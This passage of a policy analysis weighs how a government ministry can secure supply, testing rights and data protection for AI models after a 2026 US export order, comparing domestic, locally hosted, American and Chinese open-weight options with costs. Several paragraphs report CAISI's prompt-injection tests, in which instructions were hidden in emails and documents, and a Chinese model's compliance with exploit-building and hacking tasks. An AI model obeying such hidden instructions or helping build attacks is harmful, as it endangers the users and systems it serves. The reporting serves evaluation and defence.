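| Foreign open-weight model on local servers | Secure for the copy already downloaded | Good if the servers are isolated | White-box access, usually without training records |
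| Several suppliers | Better, if they are in different countries | Worse, unless the extra model runs locally | More models to test, but a chance to compare them |

### The "kill switch" debate

Within hours of the June 2026 order, European politicians cited it as proof of Europe's dependence. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* reports that Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of a "kill switch". AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders joined the calls for AI sovereignty. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of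 Trump's Anthropic crackdown*.

The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also called the order a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) sets the order alongside earlier cases in which US government action led to a loss of access to American digital services. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela, including the ability to open PDF documents, after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The council wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers, rules to make switching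 suppliers easier, and governments to reserve part of Europe's public computing power for research on leading models. It defends open-weight models partly because outsiders can audit them independently.

Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, replied that the order was probably a security measure that used the wrong legal tool. By press accounts, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. They had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American model, so they used export controls, which apply only to foreigners. Americans lost the models too, which would be odd if the order had been aimed at Europe. Christakis still criticises the secrecy, the lack of notice to allies and the use of nationality to judge danger. He wants better procedures and a shared framework.

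Losing a model causes the ministry the same immediate problem whatever Washington's motive was, but the motive affects what to do next. If Washington was responding clumsily to a security fault, notice periods and exemptions for known allied users could prevent most of the harm. If it wanted leverage, an ally could not rely on such rules. Christakis's argument fits the first two weeks well, but from 26 June the approved users of Mythos 5 were American organisations, and in September the White House asked developers to let US officials test new models before AISI did. These decisions suggest that allies come second when access is scarce, though they don't show a plan to harm Europe.

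European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin told a German science press office that Europe must develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His approach is cheaper and could include a right to test, but Anthropic's existing contracts did not prevent its customers from losing access in June. A contract binds the company but not the US government, so the approach depends heavily on whether the trade threats are believable.

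### Building a domestic model

A domestic developer could in principle satisfy all three aims. The state's courts and regulators can obtain the developer's records, and its engineers don't need a foreign export licence to work with the ministry's testers. The developer may still claim trade secrecy, but the government can settle that by contract or law.

The difficulty is cost. AI Frontiers notes that Meta will invest $125 billion this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind" over the past two years. He added that Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity a new competitor would need.

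Nine days before the order, the European Commission announced its Technological Sovereignty Package. The package aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). It would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission had not confirmed who would pay for the package. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and Cristina Caffarra, who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

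Europe has also continued to buy American AI. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that by early July the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, and was seeking access to Mythos. The EU and several European governments had also just joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains.

Some governments have adapted an existing open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. The city of Rio de Janeiro published its own model in June, and Singapore has a national model. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that both build on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, as does K2-Think from the United Arab Emirates. A government can host such a model and adapt it to its own language. But the developers of these models can document only their own fine-tuning, and whatever Alibaba's training put into the base model may still be there.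 A ministry offered a "national" model should therefore ask which model it was built on.

The army in Example B has an easier task. A target-recognition model is small, so a domestic company could train one, perhaps starting from a published vision model. The army could then read the training records, inspect the weights and have its own engineers explain the failures. None of this would need US permission if the project used no controlled American data or help. The army would still need good pictures of the enemy's vehicles and probably foreign chips, but a country can build its own narrow military model for much less money than a general-purpose one.

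### Hosting a foreign closed model

The ministry could ask an American developer to install its closed model in a national data centre. Hosting the model there protects the case files, as long as the developer has no remote connection to the servers and the ministry controls what maintenance staff can see.

Local hosting does much less to secure supply. The French council concluded that keeping data and computing on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington, but would not prevent a cut-off of American services. The seller may control the key that unlocks the weights, and it can stop sending updates and security fixes. If an American company also operates the data centre, a US order can apply to the people who run the machines.

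The machines needed for local hosting may require a US licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five named in the November chip rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that it might restrict chip exports to countries that tolerate evasion. Chips that a country already owns are safer than an API account because they keep working after a new licence requirement takes effect.

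A locked model's behaviour is no easier to inspect when the ministry hosts it locally than when it runs abroad. Local hosting lets the ministry stop the seller from changing the model without notice, so earlier test results stay valid for longer, but the ministry still needs the seller's consent for white-box access.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government offers importing countries a complete American system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to design "full-stack" packages with five layers: chips and data centres, data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care, government or defence. US officials promote the chosen packages abroad, give them priority in export licensing and refer them to federal lenders.

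Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia, and by then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI". Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on single deals without offering all five layers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

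The call for proposals gives buyers no right to inspect or test what they buy. Each consortium must describe its ownership, target markets, security measures and plans for complying with export controls, but not what it would let a customer examine. Access for testers is also not among the factors Commerce weighs when choosing packages. Selection does not guarantee an export licence, so the programme does not guarantee supply.

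On 23 November the US Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. Qatar has to meet requirements on physical security, remote access and customer identity, and US officials will monitor its compliance. The announcement mentions no rights for Qatar to test American models, though a deal about chips would not necessarily cover such rights.

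A government can still negotiate test rights in its own contract. Its chances look better in a deal designed for one customer than in a standard package, which leaves less to negotiate. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would make anyway. On that view, Washington has a reason to offer test rights, since they would be a small concession and would make American systems easier for allies to trust.

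The ministry could also ask for an open-weight model under the programme's rules. These exclude Chinese models, but a French developer's model, for example, could qualify if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. The ministry might then get weights it can read and a US-backed support contract.

### Open weights from China

An open-weight model gives the ministry white-box access without a US licence, because published software and technology are outside the EAR. The ministry can read the activations, fine-tune the model and run secret tests, and nobody abroad can delete its copy. It still can't prove from the weights how the model will behave, and developers rarely publish the training data.

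Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and access to later versions is less certain than access to those already released. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, finds that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The two committees see free distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. The committees are not neutral, but Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen also warned, without blaming China, that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing weights. A ministry that loses access to new versions can keep using the model it has, but that model will slowly go out of date.

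### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has published the most detailed official evaluations of these models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and two were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on their answers.

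To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 3^2.3, or 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

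CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

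CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a stronger model from the company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on servers it controlled, as a foreign government could. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 40.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

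CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. This matters to the ministry because its model summarises letters, and anyone can send one with hidden instructions. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

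GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. This is partly an advantage for the ministry, since no filter will interrupt its search for security flaws, but attackers benefit in the same way.

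In July, CAISI also tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and they published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

CAISI belongs to a rival state, and its parent department runs the exports programme that competes with Chinese models for customers, but some of its findings favour those models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and performance, while its 2026 evaluation found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the public tests, but outsiders have to take the results of CAISI's private tests largely on trust.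 A ministry that suspects bias should give more weight to the results it can reproduce.

### The gap and the market

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones vary with the date and the skill tested. In June 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put the gap at perhaps five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* then measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

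The House committees wrote in November that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as hacking. Their main example was a newer Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The Zhipu model appeared five months after Mythos Preview, so the example suggests that the gap has narrowed somewhat, not that it has closed.

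A five-month delay matters little for summarising case files. AI Frontiers argues that most work in the European economy does not need the most capable model, but makes an exception for some cyberdefence. If attackers have the newest closed model and the ministry has an older open one, the attackers may find flaws in the ministry's software that the ministry missed.

Many users have already accepted this trade-off. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many different models, so its customers are mostly people who shop around. The figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they do not measure share of the world market.

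### The price of hosting and testing

At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would almost fill two machines with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, so suppose the ministry rents three. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, they would cost

24 × $5 × 8,760 hours ≈ $1.05 million a year,

before staff and spare capacity. Now suppose the ministry processes a million case files a year, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output for each. At the price Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, this would cost $120,000. At DeepSeek's price for V4 Pro, it would cost about $21,000.

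Hosting would therefore cost the ministry nearly nine times as much as using the best American model, mainly because its machines would be idle most of the time. If nine ministries of this size shared the machines, each would pay about as much as it would for the American model. A smaller model that fits on one machine would cut the ministry's hosting bill by two-thirds, which supports a suggestion by Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models.

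Not every organisation will pay extra for control. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British organisations said that cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI. A government could reasonably pay for local hosting only where losing the service or leaking the data would do serious harm.

Running tests is cheap by comparison. One of CAISI's public hacking benchmarks has 285 challenges. If the model used a million tokens on each, the whole set would cost about $1,000 at DeepSeek's output price. The ministry should first reproduce a few of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did, to check that it has set the model up correctly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without the prompt its developer recommends. The ministry can then test the model on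 its own private case files and against the known hijacking attacks, and repeat both tests after every change.

Staff cost more than computing. Ten specialists at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, which a medium-sized state can afford and several small states could share. The team could check performance, security and the effects of fine-tuning. It could also search for hidden behaviour with published white-box tools, though these often fail to detect it. It could not reconstruct missing training records or afford to repeat a leading model's training.

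### A second supplier

If the ministry already has an API account with one company, it can easily follow Carney's advice by opening an account with another. This would have worked in June, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But using two American suppliers protects the ministry only from trouble at one company, not from a wider decision in Washington, such as the request that delayed GPT-5.6 for foreign customers.

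An open-weight model on local servers is a better back-up. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some applications, and that open ones carried relatively little risk. His view is reasonable for writing summaries on an isolated network, where the model cannot send anything out and staff can check its work, but less reasonable for finding flaws in government software, where the effects of a backdoor could go unnoticed.

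With a second model, the ministry can also look for mistakes by running the same files through both and having staff read those where the answers differ. If each model got 2 per cent of files wrong independently, both would be wrong on only 0.04 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, since models are trained on much of the same text. The House committees also accuse Chinese developers of training on the answers of American models, and a model trained this way may repeat the original's mistakes.

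The reserve model is useful only if the ministry has tested it before it is needed. Staff have to know which tasks it does badly, and the ministry's software has to work with both models. One office could switch to the reserve for a week each year to find out what breaks while the main supplier is still available.
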